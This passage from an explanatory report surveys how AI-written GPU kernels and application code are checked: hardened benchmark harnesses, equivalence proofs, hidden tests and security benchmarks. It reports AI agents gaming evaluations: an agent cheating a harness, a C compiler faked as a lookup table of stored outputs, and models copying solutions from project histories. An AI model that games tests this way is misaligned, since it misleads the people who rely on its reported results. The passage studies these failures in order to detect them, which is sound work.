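Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, tried to automate the repairs. One AI agent tries to get a high score without doing the task, and a second changes the harness to block whatever worked. The change counts only if the new harness accepts an honest solution. The cycle repeats until the first agent can't find another way to cheat or the budget runs out. Fixes to the shared parts of the harness carry over to other tasks.

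On KernelBench, the repaired harness stopped every attack in the tests. Before the repairs, 62% of attacks based on publicly known exploits had succeeded. Gemini 3 Flash made the repairs, but they also held against two stronger models. Without hints, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 76% to 0%, and Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 61% to 0%. The agent that attacked the harness during the repairs was weaker than these models, but it could read the harness's code and they couldn't, which seems to have made up for the difference.

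These results are encouraging but limited. Zhong and colleagues ran the final attacks on only one task, a matrix multiplication, because all the level 1 tasks share the same harness. That tests the harness well, but a matrix multiplication offers fewer shortcuts that depend on the input values than ReLU does. The repairs blocked a standard PyTorch function for compiling CUDA code, which *KernelBench-Verified* also uses. Some attacks may have failed because the harness had become too strict for legitimate kernels as well. Nobody had trained the attacking models against the repaired harness, and such training could reveal exploits that a few attempts miss.

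The same method did less well on Terminal Bench, a set of varied command-line tasks for agents, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 39% to 17%. Sharing fixes also helped there, because similar exploits recur across tasks. But the shared fixes cover only the test code that the tasks have in common, and each task also has its own tests.

For kernels, exploits of the harness will probably become rare. All tasks can share one harness, running it in a separate process blocks many kinds of interference, and comparing results with the hardware limits exposes the most extreme ones. Shortcuts that depend on the test values are harder to eliminate. *KernelBench-Verified* notes that its four sets of inputs are fixed, so a model could learn to anticipate them. It also notes that an agent could adjust its kernel to the hidden tests if it finds out which ones it failed. Keeping a final set of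 inputs that never produces feedback makes such shortcuts harder, but any set covers only a tiny share of the possible values.

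## Proving a kernel equivalent to its reference

An equivalence proof is a machine-checked argument that two programs give the same output on every valid input, whereas a test harness can try only a small fraction of them. For a GPU kernel, the proof must also hold for every order in which the threads might run.

The ReLU kernel with the false 374-fold speedup couldn't be proved equivalent to its reference, because at the tested shape it returns the wrong answer for every negative number. Martínez and Sorensen found softmax kernels that KernelBench accepted even though one skipped half of its outputs and another stored every value one position too far right. Both errors were smaller than KernelBench's tolerance. An equivalence proof has no tolerance, so neither kernel could be proved equivalent.

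### Why kernels suit proof

No method can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they always give the same output. Equivalence is easier to prove for kernels than for most programs because the programmer settles much of a kernel's behaviour before it runs.

Engineers usually write a fast kernel for arrays of particular sizes. A loop over a row of 1,024 numbers then runs exactly 1,024 times, so a tool can write out every step. The memory addresses also rarely depend on the data. In the softmax kernel shown earlier, thread 5 writes its result to slot 5, whatever its value. Driscoll and colleagues cite a survey in which 59.5% of 2,770 GPU programs had regular memory accesses like these, and argue that the kernels that dominate AI workloads fit the pattern well. A kernel that picks the largest few numbers from a list is an exception, because the numbers determine which data it moves and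 where.

Barriers also help, because they divide a kernel's work into phases. Two threads that each take ten steps in a phase can interleave in 184,756 ways, but every order gives the same result if neither thread touches data that the other writes during that phase. A tool that has ruled out races therefore needs to examine only one order.

### Online softmax

The naive softmax kernel stores all the exponentials before adding them up and fails on rows with large numbers, such as 100. Online softmax, which FlashAttention uses, avoids both problems by computing each exponential relative to the running maximum.

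```cuda
__global__ void softmax_online(const float *in, float *out, int n) {
    int t = threadIdx.x;
    float top = -INFINITY;         // largest number so far
    float total = 0.0f;            // sum relative to top
    for (int j = 0; j < n; j++) {
        float next = fmaxf(top, in[j]);
        total = total * expf(top - next) + expf(in[j] - next);
        top = next;
    }
    out[t] = expf(in[t] - top) / total;
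}
```

When a larger number appears, the kernel multiplies the old sum by exp(old maximum − new maximum), so that all the terms are relative to the same maximum. For the row 1, 2, 3, 4, the sum develops like this:

| Number read | Largest so far | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 × 0.368 + 1 = 1.368 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.368 × 0.368 + 1 = 1.503 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.503 × 0.368 + 1 = 1.553 |

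The first output is exp(1 − 4) / 1.553, or 0.032. The naive kernel divides 2.72 by 84.8 and gets the same number. Agreement on one row doesn't prove agreement on every row, and the two loops look so different that a reader needs some algebra to see why their results should always match.

### How Volta proves the two kernels equal

Volta, a tool by Driscoll and colleagues, does this algebra automatically and also detects races. It reads PTX, the low-level code that NVIDIA's compiler produces from CUDA.

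Volta first replaces the four numbers with the symbols x₁ to x₄ and runs the naive kernel on them, one thread at a time. Where the real kernel would store 2.72, Volta stores exp(x₁). At the end it has a formula for each output, such as

y₁ = exp(x₁) / (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + exp(x₃) + exp(x₄))

Volta also checks for races during this run. Driscoll and colleagues proved that if one order of the threads reveals no race, every other order leads to the same formulas. Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs, confirmed the central step. If the run doesn't get stuck at a barrier, no other order will get stuck either.

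Volta then runs the online kernel. Write M₂ for the larger of x₁ and x₂, M₃ for the largest of the first three numbers and M₄ for the largest of all four. The formula for the first output is

y₁ = exp(x₁ − M₄) / D

D = ((exp(x₁ − M₂) + exp(x₂ − M₂)) × exp(M₂ − M₃) + exp(x₃ − M₃)) × exp(M₃ − M₄) + exp(x₄ − M₄)

Next, Volta multiplies out the brackets. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the first term becomes exp(x₁ − M₂ + M₂ − M₃ + M₃ − M₄). M₂ and M₃ cancel, which leaves exp(x₁ − M₄). The other terms simplify in the same way:

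D = exp(x₁ − M₄) + exp(x₂ − M₄) + exp(x₃ − M₄) + exp(x₄ − M₄)

To compare the two fractions, Volta in effect multiplies each numerator by the other fraction's denominator and subtracts. One product contains exp(x₁) × exp(x₂ − M₄) and the other contains exp(x₁ − M₄) × exp(x₂). Both equal exp(x₁ + x₂ − M₄), so they cancel. The other three pairs also cancel, so the difference is zero.

If a difference could be zero for every input without its terms cancelling, Volta would reject a correct kernel. Driscoll and colleagues prove that this can't happen for sums of terms of the form p × exp(h), where p and h are polynomials in the inputs. After Volta combines the terms with the same h, the sum is zero everywhere only if every p is zero. With a single variable, this is because the fastest-growing exponential eventually outweighs all the others, so its p must be zero, and the same argument then applies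 to the next one. The proof doesn't cover maxima or exponentials inside exponentials, but Volta can simplify the common cases.

Z3, a widely used general-purpose solver, does much worse on these formulas. It couldn't determine whether any output of the three FlashAttention kernels matched the reference, even with the rule for multiplying exponentials and five minutes of running time.

### Running times and conditions

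Volta took less than four minutes on every kernel in the tests:

| Kernel | Who wrote it | Running both kernels on symbols | Comparing the formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of 128 numbers | People | 0.002 s | 0.0004 s |
| Matrix multiplication, 64 × 64 block of the output | People | 30–39 s | 90–94 s |
| FlashAttention, three versions | People | 4–8 s | 154 s |
| Matrix multiplication, 32 × 32 block of the output | Claude Code | 28–40 s | 13 s |
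| Convolution | A language model, over 13 rounds | 32 s | 14 s |

The AI-written convolution ran at 1.8 times PyTorch's speed. While verifying it, Driscoll and colleagues also found a kind of error that NVIDIA's sanitizers can miss. In their example, 64 threads read from a shared array with 48 slots, and the kernel ignores the extra values. Volta rejects this code, which runs without visible problems on three generations of GPU but isn't guaranteed to work on future chips.

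These results hold only if the number of threads, the array sizes, the addresses and the direction of every branch are known in advance. Driscoll and colleagues call thread blocks that meet these conditions "structured", and Volta stops with an error if a kernel doesn't meet them. Volta also can't handle square roots of input values, so it can't check common operations that rescale a row by its typical size.

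The tests used Volta to compare only the first block of each kernel with the first block of its reference, on the assumption that the other blocks behave the same way. This check could miss errors at the edge of an array. For example, the convolution's output has 302,500 columns, which don't divide evenly into blocks of 128, so the last block has only 36 columns to fill. A mistake in how the kernel handles those columns wouldn't appear in the first block. Volta could check every block separately, but that might take too long for a large model.

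Volta also treats numbers as exact. In the softmax proof, M₄ cancels whatever its value, so the proof would still hold if the kernel subtracted the smallest number in the row instead of the largest. On the row 0, 100, that kernel would have to calculate exp(100) and would overflow. The naive kernel also overflows on this row, although Volta correctly proves that it matches the online version in exact arithmetic.

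### LARK and its machine model

Volta's reference is itself a GPU kernel, so someone has to make sure that it is right. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) compares kernels with PyTorch programs instead. AI agents write proofs for the proof assistant Lean, which checks every step and rejects any proof that contains a mistake.

Before any kernel arrives, LARK has a model of the GPU in Lean, which defines its memory, its barriers and the effect of each operation. The system then handles each kernel in four steps:

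1. An ordinary program with no AI in it translates the kernel into Lean. Another program turns the translation back into text, which must match the original byte for byte.
2. LARK generates a proof that no two threads conflict between barriers. If Lean rejects that proof, an agent tries to write one. LARK rejects any kernel that still has no proof.
3. An agent divides the kernel into segments, such as a loop body that runs 16 times, and proves that the segments together do the same as the original.
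4. An agent proves that the segments compute the same function as the PyTorch program.

The second step catches errors that tests can easily miss. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a matrix multiplication kernel of about 300 lines overwrites shared memory without a barrier first, so other threads may still be reading that memory. The kernel can pass every test on a GPU whose threads happen to finish reading in time. LARK's proof fails and identifies two threads that use the same memory cell.

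Dividing the kernel into segments saves the agent from proving the same loop body again at every instruction. Without this step, Opus 5.5 used 29% more input tokens on one FlashAttention kernel, but GLM 5.3 did better on two short kernels.

The agents have to prove a theorem that LARK builds from the PyTorch program, the list of the kernel's arguments and the launch settings. Because the agents don't write the theorem themselves, they can't prove something easier than the task, as models did in AlgoVeri. LARK also rejects proofs that contain `sorry` or add assumptions beyond Lean's standard axioms.

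### What LARK proved

The tests used tasks from KernelCraft, another benchmark for AI-written kernels. Zhang and colleagues generated one kernel for each task and language, so every model tried to verify the same code.

Level 1 has 12 tasks, each a single operation. GLM 5.3 verified 10 kernels in PTX, 9 in CUDA and 10 in HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA. In each language, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna verified only the three simplest kernels, which process each number separately. Level 2 has five tasks, including FlashAttention, that each combine several operations. Opus 5.5 verified all five in PTX, while GLM 5.3 verified one.

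All the failures on these tasks came from agents that gave up or ran out of attempts or money, not from faults in the kernels. A rejection therefore doesn't mean that a kernel is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues also made 42 faulty kernels by changing one detail in a verified one, such as a barrier, an address or the range of a loop. LARK rejected all 42. Each time, it found a specific problem, such as a race or a difference from the reference, instead of running out of attempts.

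Verification with GLM 5.3 cost about $73 for each kernel it proved in PTX or CUDA, including the cost of failures. Zhang and colleagues conclude that verification can keep pace with generation. This seems optimistic for a search that produces hundreds of candidates, since verifying 300 kernels at that price would cost about $22,000. It makes more sense to test all the candidates first and verify only the winner.

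### Ten production kernels

Zhang and colleagues also tried LARK on ten human-written kernels from open-source AI software such as vLLM and SGLang, which serve language models. LARK verified nine, but the researchers had to adapt the kernels first, and in eight of the nine the changes affected what the code does. Some changes were minor, such as replacing a 64-bit index with a 32-bit one. In a matrix multiplication kernel, a larger change removed the step that unpacks compressed 4-bit weights. The proof therefore doesn't cover that step, although it is part of the reason to use the kernel.

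The tenth kernel, a softmax from llm.c, a small program for training language models, had a real data race. In its last pass, threads near the end of a row read the row's final output cell while another thread may be writing to it. The kernel then discards the value it read, so the race doesn't affect the output on the tested shapes and comparing outputs can't reveal it. Racecheck would miss it too, since the output array is in main memory.

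LARK rejects harmless races as well as harmful ones. In this case, a one-line change was enough to remove the race. Each thread now reads only the cell it later writes, and Opus 5.5 verified the new version.

### A safety proof, a verified language and floating-point numbers

Other systems prove less about each kernel, have the AI write in a different language, or account for the rounding that Volta and LARK leave out.

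ProofWright, built by Chatterjee and colleagues, mainly proves safety. An AI agent adds notes to the CUDA code stating which memory each thread may use, and a tool named VerCors checks those notes. A thread needs a permission of 1 to write to a location and any fraction above 0 to read it, and the permissions for each location can't add up to more than 1. Two threads can therefore read the same location at once, but no thread can write to it while another has access. ProofWright proved 74% of KernelBench's level 1 kernels safe this way. It proved equivalence for only 14%, all of which process each number separately.

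The 74% covers only safety, so it isn't comparable with LARK's results. A company could use ProofWright in place of some sanitizer runs, but not in place of comparing outputs.

Martínez and Sorensen had AI agents write kernels in Kuiper, a language in which the programmer states what the code does and proves it. A program becomes CUDA code only after a checker has accepted the proof. The agents produced verified solutions to all 100 tasks in KernelBench's level 1. One proof can cover a family of kernels with different number formats and memory layouts. But Kuiper can't verify existing CUDA kernels. Some of the 100 specifications are also only approximate, so their proofs establish that the algebra is right but don't bound the numerical error.

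Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026), in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, use Lean to reason about 32-bit floating-point numbers. Their system compares the CUDA kernel with a PyTorch program, while VerCors checks its safety. They chose 30 KernelBench tasks that their translator could handle and gave each model up to five attempts per task:

| Model | Equivalence proved | Safety proved | Both proved for the same kernel |
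|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 23 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 23 | 11 |

The last column matters most because the equivalence proof treats the kernel as a program that runs one step at a time, which is valid only if the kernel has no races.

Checking kernels in floating-point arithmetic reveals differences that exact arithmetic hides. On softmax, GPT-5.6 Terra used `fmaxf` in all five attempts, and the system rejected every one because `fmaxf` drops NaN values that the reference keeps. Opus 5 avoided the function and passed. The system also rejected a ReLU kernel from Opus 5 that returned −0 where the reference returned +0. Floating-point comparisons treat the two zeros as equal, so few users would notice the difference.

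Because the proof is this precise, the kernel has to follow the reference closely. Lean has no exact definition of the GPU's exponential function, so Browne and colleagues treat it as an unknown function that is the same in the kernel and the reference. The proof can't use the rule exp(a) × exp(b) = exp(a + b), which is only approximately true after rounding. Online softmax depends on that rule, so this system couldn't prove it equal to the naive version. The specification also fixes the order of additions, so a kernel that splits a long sum among many threads would fail, even though this is one of the main ways to make a kernel fast.

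### What the proofs leave out

The table compares the five systems. "Exact" means that the proof ignores rounding.

| System | Compares the kernel with | Arithmetic | Races | Access outside the arrays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volta | Another kernel | Exact | Ruled out in the block it checks | Checked in the same block |
| LARK | A PyTorch program | Exact | Ruled out | Not covered |
| ProofWright | A PyTorch program, for simple kernels | Exact | Ruled out | Ruled out |
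| Kuiper | A specification in Kuiper | Exact or approximate, with no error limit | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Browne and colleagues' system | A PyTorch program | 32-bit, with an unknown exponential | Ruled out if VerCors succeeds | Ruled out if VerCors succeeds |

Rounding is the largest gap in an equivalence proof, because a mathematically correct kernel can still give very different numbers from the reference. Martínez and Sorensen tried a textbook matrix multiplication on a KernelBench task and got a maximum difference of 53.5, which they attribute to numerical error. That kernel would pass a proof that assumes exact arithmetic, so a company still needs to compare outputs at realistic sizes, with a tolerance suited to the number format.

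LARK models GPU memory as unbounded, so a kernel that writes past the end of its output can still count as equivalent to the reference, although on a real GPU it might corrupt another array. Also running memcheck is useful, but it covers only the inputs tested.

A proof also holds only for the model of the GPU, which may differ from the real one. Zhang and colleagues test the model's definition of each operation by running it on a GPU with random inputs. These tests revealed that the model defined one instruction as eˣ when the hardware computes 2ˣ. With that mistake, LARK could have verified kernels that gave badly wrong answers. The tests make such errors less likely, but like kernel tests, they cover only a sample of inputs and can miss errors.

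None of these proofs shows that a kernel is fast. Zhang and colleagues separately timed all 17 PTX kernels from the KernelCraft tasks on an H100, including the two that no model had verified. The kernels averaged 5.5 times the speed of eager PyTorch and 2.6 times that of `torch.compile`. But most took between 2 and 11 microseconds, so kernel launch time probably strongly affected the comparison.

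LARK's restrictions can also make kernels slower. LARK rejects background copies, some of the newest matrix instructions and the bf16 format. NVIDIA's library uses such copies and instructions to multiply batches of matrices. On this task, it ran 1.3 times as fast as the PTX kernel that Zhang and colleagues timed and 2.3 times as fast as the CUDA kernel, though no model had verified either one.

### What people still have to review

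Zhang and colleagues use the term "trust boundary" for everything that a theorem relies on but Lean doesn't check. LARK fixes the list of these items before it receives a kernel and prints the list with every result. People review part of the list once for each programming language. That part includes the model of the GPU, the definitions of its operations, and the program that turns the translated kernel back into text. For PTX, that program has 320 lines.

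The other part needs a review for each task. For softmax, a reviewer would check the Lean definition of the function, the length of the row, the number format, where the input and output are in memory, and how many threads the program launches. If an AI then writes 50 softmax kernels for the same task, nobody has to repeat the review. The program that launches the kernel also has to use these settings, so the AI shouldn't be free to change it.

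Proving equivalence saves the most work when a company keeps generating new kernels for the same operations, because setup takes a lot of work. Adding CUDA to a system that already handled PTX took up to 39 person-days and about 35,000 lines of code, although adding AMD's HIP after that took less than half as much code. For a single kernel, reading the code or using an existing checker would probably take less work.

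The Lean version of the PyTorch program deserves the most scrutiny, because AI agents help write it and no proof shows that it matches the original. LARK only compares the two on random inputs. If the Lean version left out a special case that the random inputs also missed, every kernel verified against it could have the same error. But the Lean definition of softmax is short, and a person can read it much more easily than hundreds of lines of PTX.

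## Why application code has no equivalent check

Comparing outputs and proving equivalence both require a definition of the correct result. For softmax, a short formula provides it, but for application code someone usually has to work out what the code should do, even when the feature is small.

### A refund rule in two sentences

Suppose the owner of a web shop writes: "Staff can refund an order. Refunds above $500 need a manager's approval." An AI system builds the feature, and a developer writes the obvious tests, each of which starts with a new $1,000 order:

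```python
def test_small_refund_is_paid():
    r = refund(order, 80, by=clerk)
    assert r.status == "paid"

def test_exactly_500_needs_no_approval():
    r = refund(order, 500, by=clerk)
    assert r.status == "paid"

def test_large_refund_waits_for_a_manager():
    r = refund(order, 600, by=clerk)
    assert r.status == "waiting"
    approve(r, by=manager)
    assert r.status == "paid"

def test_clerk_cannot_approve():
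    r = refund(order, 600, by=clerk)
    approve(r, by=clerk)
    assert r.status == "waiting"
```

These tests follow directly from the owner's two sentences, but very different programs can pass all four:

| Situation | One program that passes | Another program that passes |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk refunds $300 twice on a $600 order | Pays both, because each is below the limit | Holds the second, because the total is above the limit |
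| A customer paid €480 | Compares 480 with 500 | Converts the amount to dollars first |
| A manager requests a $600 refund herself | Pays it at once | Waits for a second manager |
| Two clerks refund the same order at the same moment | Pays one and rejects the other | Holds both until a manager chooses |
| A manager approves a refund | Stores only the new status | Stores who approved it, when and why |

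Five rows with two options each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The tests give the same result for all of them, so the owner has to choose. A family business might let a manager approve her own refunds, while a chain that has lost money to fraud might not. Copying another shop's refund program would fill in every row, but with that shop's policies.

The two clerks' requests can also cause a problem that doesn't depend on policy. If the order was for $400 and both requests check it before either has recorded a payment, the program may pay out $800. No shop wants that, so a developer can test for it without asking the owner. The bug resembles the data race in the softmax kernel, but a GPU sanitizer can't detect it because the two requests may run on different servers and share only the database. Tests that send one request at a time will also miss it.

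An AI system could probably list most of these questions if asked. It could also guess the answers, but then it would be setting the shop's refund policy.

### The oracle problem

In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether a program behaved correctly. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys the difficulty of getting one. Researchers have worked for decades on generating test inputs automatically, but a tool that produces a million refund requests still can't determine which ones the program should pay.

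Barr and colleagues sort the research by where the oracle comes from. Their categories also show how the two kinds of code differ:

| Source of the oracle | Softmax kernel | Refund feature |
|---|---|---|
| A formal specification | The formula | Nobody has written one |
| Something that already exists, such as an older version | The reference program | The old program, for behaviour that should stay the same |
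| Faults that are wrong in almost any program | Crashes, memory errors, data races | Crashes and hangs |
| A person's judgment | Choosing the tolerance and the range of inputs | Everything else |

Most testers in industry, they write, have no formal specification and no automatic oracle, so they have to check the results by hand.

Testers can get part of an oracle from relationships between outputs, a method called metamorphic testing. For softmax, adding 5 to every number in a row should leave the result unchanged, and a tester can check this without knowing the correct result. A similar rule for refunds might be that refunding $100 and then $200 has the same effect as refunding $300 at once. But if the $500 limit applies to each refund, two refunds of $300 differ from one of $600, because only the single refund needs a manager. Whether the rule holds depends on the owner's answer to the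 question in the first row of the earlier table.

An oracle is unsound if it accepts incorrect code and incomplete if it rejects correct code. Barr and colleagues note that an oracle generally can't be both sound and complete. Studies of AI-written code have found many tests that are unsound and many that are incomplete.

### Tests that accept wrong code

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, an AI system receives a real bug report or request and has to change the project's code to address it. The system can't see the tests used to check its change, which include those that came with the human developer's fix. OpenAI published the set in 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate problems and removed those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests.

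Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, collected 11,041 changes that had passed these tests, written by the 30 highest-ranked AI agents. They had a language model write stronger tests. The model first added tests for relevant lines of code that the existing tests never ran. Then it wrote plausible but wrong fixes that still passed, and added tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' changes (19.8%), and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

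The researchers examined 100 of the rejected changes by hand. In 47 the logic was wrong, and in 35 the change handled the main case but missed others. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports that 36.4% of the changes it judged certainly incorrect went wrong because the AI had altered additional behaviour and made a mistake there.

The stronger tests were also wrong for 53 of the 500 problems, because they required details of the human developer's fix. Yu and colleagues corrected those tests. Excluding the 53 problems instead lowers the count to 1,683 rejected changes, or 15.2% of the original total.

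Even some of the remaining rejections are debatable. In one problem, the AI has to change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The password must be passed as text, but 25 changes don't convert it, so they fail if someone has entered a number such as 12345 without quotation marks. The original tests used only text passwords. Yu and colleagues count the 25 changes as wrong because the human developer's fix does the conversion. But the request, as they summarise it, doesn't mention passwords that aren't text. Someone has to decide whether Django should accept them, just as the shop's owner has to decide about euros.

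### Tests that reject right code

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines the opposite mistake. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138, or about 82.

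In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a fix for three bugs.

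The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered problems that a good model kept failing, and those are more likely to have unfair tests. If none of the other 362 problems had unfair tests, the overall rate would be about 16%. Auditing failed problems is also a poor way to find tests that are too easy to pass, so the results don't conflict with those of Yu and colleagues.

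Unfair tests can also make a pass misleading. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description doesn't specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from Django's later releases. Passing such a test doesn't show that the model could write a company's new refund feature, which has no published solution to learn from.

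OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from OpenAI, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, counted 200 broken tasks, while engineers reviewing the same flagged tasks counted 249. Besides strict tests and vague or misleading descriptions, the engineers found tests that let incomplete solutions pass. They named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Weak tests seem to be harder to recognise than unfair ones, perhaps because they don't cause failures that a reviewer would notice.

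According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

### What maintainers would accept

In March 2026, METR published a study that used human reviewers as the oracle. Four maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes) for scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three projects in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. All the pull requests had passed the benchmark's tests, but the maintainers would have rejected about half of them, even after METR adjusted for how strict and inconsistent reviewers can be.

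To make that adjustment, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, without telling the maintainers who had written each change. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

Code review meets Wei's condition of agreed truth much less well than a kernel comparison does. Experienced maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their own projects had already merged. They rated these changes as about 90% of the way to acceptable on average, so most of the disagreement was probably about details. Two people who run the same kernel comparison with the same inputs and tolerance should nearly always get the same result.

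The maintainers rejected AI-written changes for three main reasons: the change didn't properly solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Newer Claude models had fewer basic failures, and more of their problems were about quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Claude models.

METR doesn't conclude that AI systems can't write acceptable changes. Each agent had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the quality problems. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the newest is Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the review easier to pass than a real one.

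METR also had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. They found a wrongly rejected change in only one of those problems. OpenAI's much higher figure instead counts problems whose tests could reject a correct solution, and an AI's solution to such a problem may still be wrong for other reasons. METR's sample was also small and not random.

### Visible and hidden tests

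One way to check application code more reliably is to write better tests and hide some of them from the AI. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) tried this in *SpecBench* on 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system of about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification and visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine the same features. For a database, for example, the visible tests check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query. A reference solution passes all the tests, so they don't contradict each other.

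Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, depending on how the researchers organised its search for solutions. The gap was larger for weaker models.

The gap also grew with program size. The abstract gives the increase as 28 points for every tenfold increase in code. In the results, the figure is 27 points and describes the runs with the largest gaps (the 90th percentile), not typical ones. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so it doesn't reliably predict the gap for a particular task.

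In the most extreme case, the agent was asked to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in the table and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search discarded it because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

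Deliberate tricks like this were rare. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", but most of it came from programs whose parts worked separately but failed when combined. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. The refund feature could fail in the same way. Approvals and currency conversion might each work, but a refund in euros that waits a week for approval could use the wrong exchange rate.

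Showing the agents more tests had mixed results. When the visible tests included combinations of features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but on the C compiler it grew by 25 points. Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap either.

Human supervision didn't remove it entirely. Zhao and colleagues also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude had written under continuous supervision. The compiler passed a well-known suite of more than 900 test programs. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all the failures involved invalid programs, such as one that calls a function with too many arguments. The compiler accepted these without reporting an error, because the well-known suite contains only valid programs.

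Kernels have a similar problem. In earlier work on 43 KernelBench tasks, the same group found that 73.8% of optimisations improved the kernel's own speed score without speeding up the training of a complete model. That figure may overstate the problem, since a real gain in one small kernel can be too small to notice in the time of a whole training run. But a company can check whether an optimisation helps by measuring the complete model's speed.

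SpecBench's tests could also rely on the established rules of C and database queries to determine which outputs were right. The shop has no such rules for split refunds, so nobody can write hidden tests for them until the owner decides how they should work.

### Why security doesn't show in the output

Suppose the shop's web page sends the server the role of the person approving a refund, and the server accepts it without checking. All four refund tests pass, because the test for a clerk sends the correct role, "clerk". But anyone who edits the message to say "manager" can approve a refund of any size. A secure program would produce different outputs only when someone sends a false role, so a tester has to think of trying that.

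*Last Secure Code Benchmark* measures how often AI agents leave security vulnerabilities in the code they write. It builds 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities, with specifications that describe what the code should do without mentioning security. Hidden tests check whether the program works and then attack it. Six leading agents wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the best of them, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%.

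The results depended heavily on what the defence required:

| Type of weakness | Attempts that were working and secure |
|---|---|
| Memory errors | 34.3% |
| Access to the wrong files | 24.3% |
| Input that the program runs as a command | 23.9% |
| Missing limits on who may do what | 18.3% |
| Requests that make the server contact a forbidden address | 2.4% |
| Revealing data that should stay private | 0.7% |

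A programmer can prevent many memory errors by checking an array's length near the line that uses it, but keeping data private requires knowing which data is private, and the specification didn't say. Adding a sentence asking for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 24.7% to 46.2%, but scores for private data and forbidden addresses stayed very low. This suggests that the agents knew more about security than they had used, but couldn't work out the unstated policies.

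Ordinary code is probably less vulnerable than these figures imply, because the benchmark draws on places where a real project had already made a mistake, and favours difficult ones. Estimates from other studies vary widely. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) reports exploitable flaws in more than 70% of the working code that agents wrote for its tasks, while *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* cites a study that found them in at least 11% of 2,500 websites written by GPT-4.

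A written policy doesn't help if the tests don't check for it and the agent doesn't follow it. In *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), the model Kimi 2.6 wrote three programs that reassemble network messages from fragments. The instructions included a rule about overlapping fragments, but the programs didn't implement it. All three passed every public test, yet 22 of 25 attacks on them succeeded. In a different setup, the same model followed the rule, and only 2 of 27 attacks succeeded.

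Repairing code until it passes tests can even make it less secure. For another model in the same study, 25% of attacks on its web code succeeded when it had no tests, and 42% succeeded when it could use test results to fix the code. The rate was 25% again in a third setup, so the effect may not be general.

Some flaws don't show up in normal use. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes ten cases in which an agent wrote a password or signing key directly into the code. Logging in works, but anyone who can read the code can also read the secret.

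### Why maintainability doesn't show either

Two refund programs can give the same output for every possible request and still differ in how hard they are to change. One might store the $500 limit in a single setting, while the other repeats the number 500 in seven places. If the owner raises the limit to $750, a developer changes one line in the first program, but in the second has to find all seven copies and might miss the one in the code that emails managers.

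Comparing two programs' outputs can't show which is easier to change, and neither can a proof that the programs are equivalent. Automatic tools can find repeated numbers or very long functions, but they can't determine whether a 500 in the code is the refund limit or the width of an image. Kernels can be hard to change too, but a company can often replace a kernel completely without changing the rest of its software.

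### Whether formal proof can extend to applications

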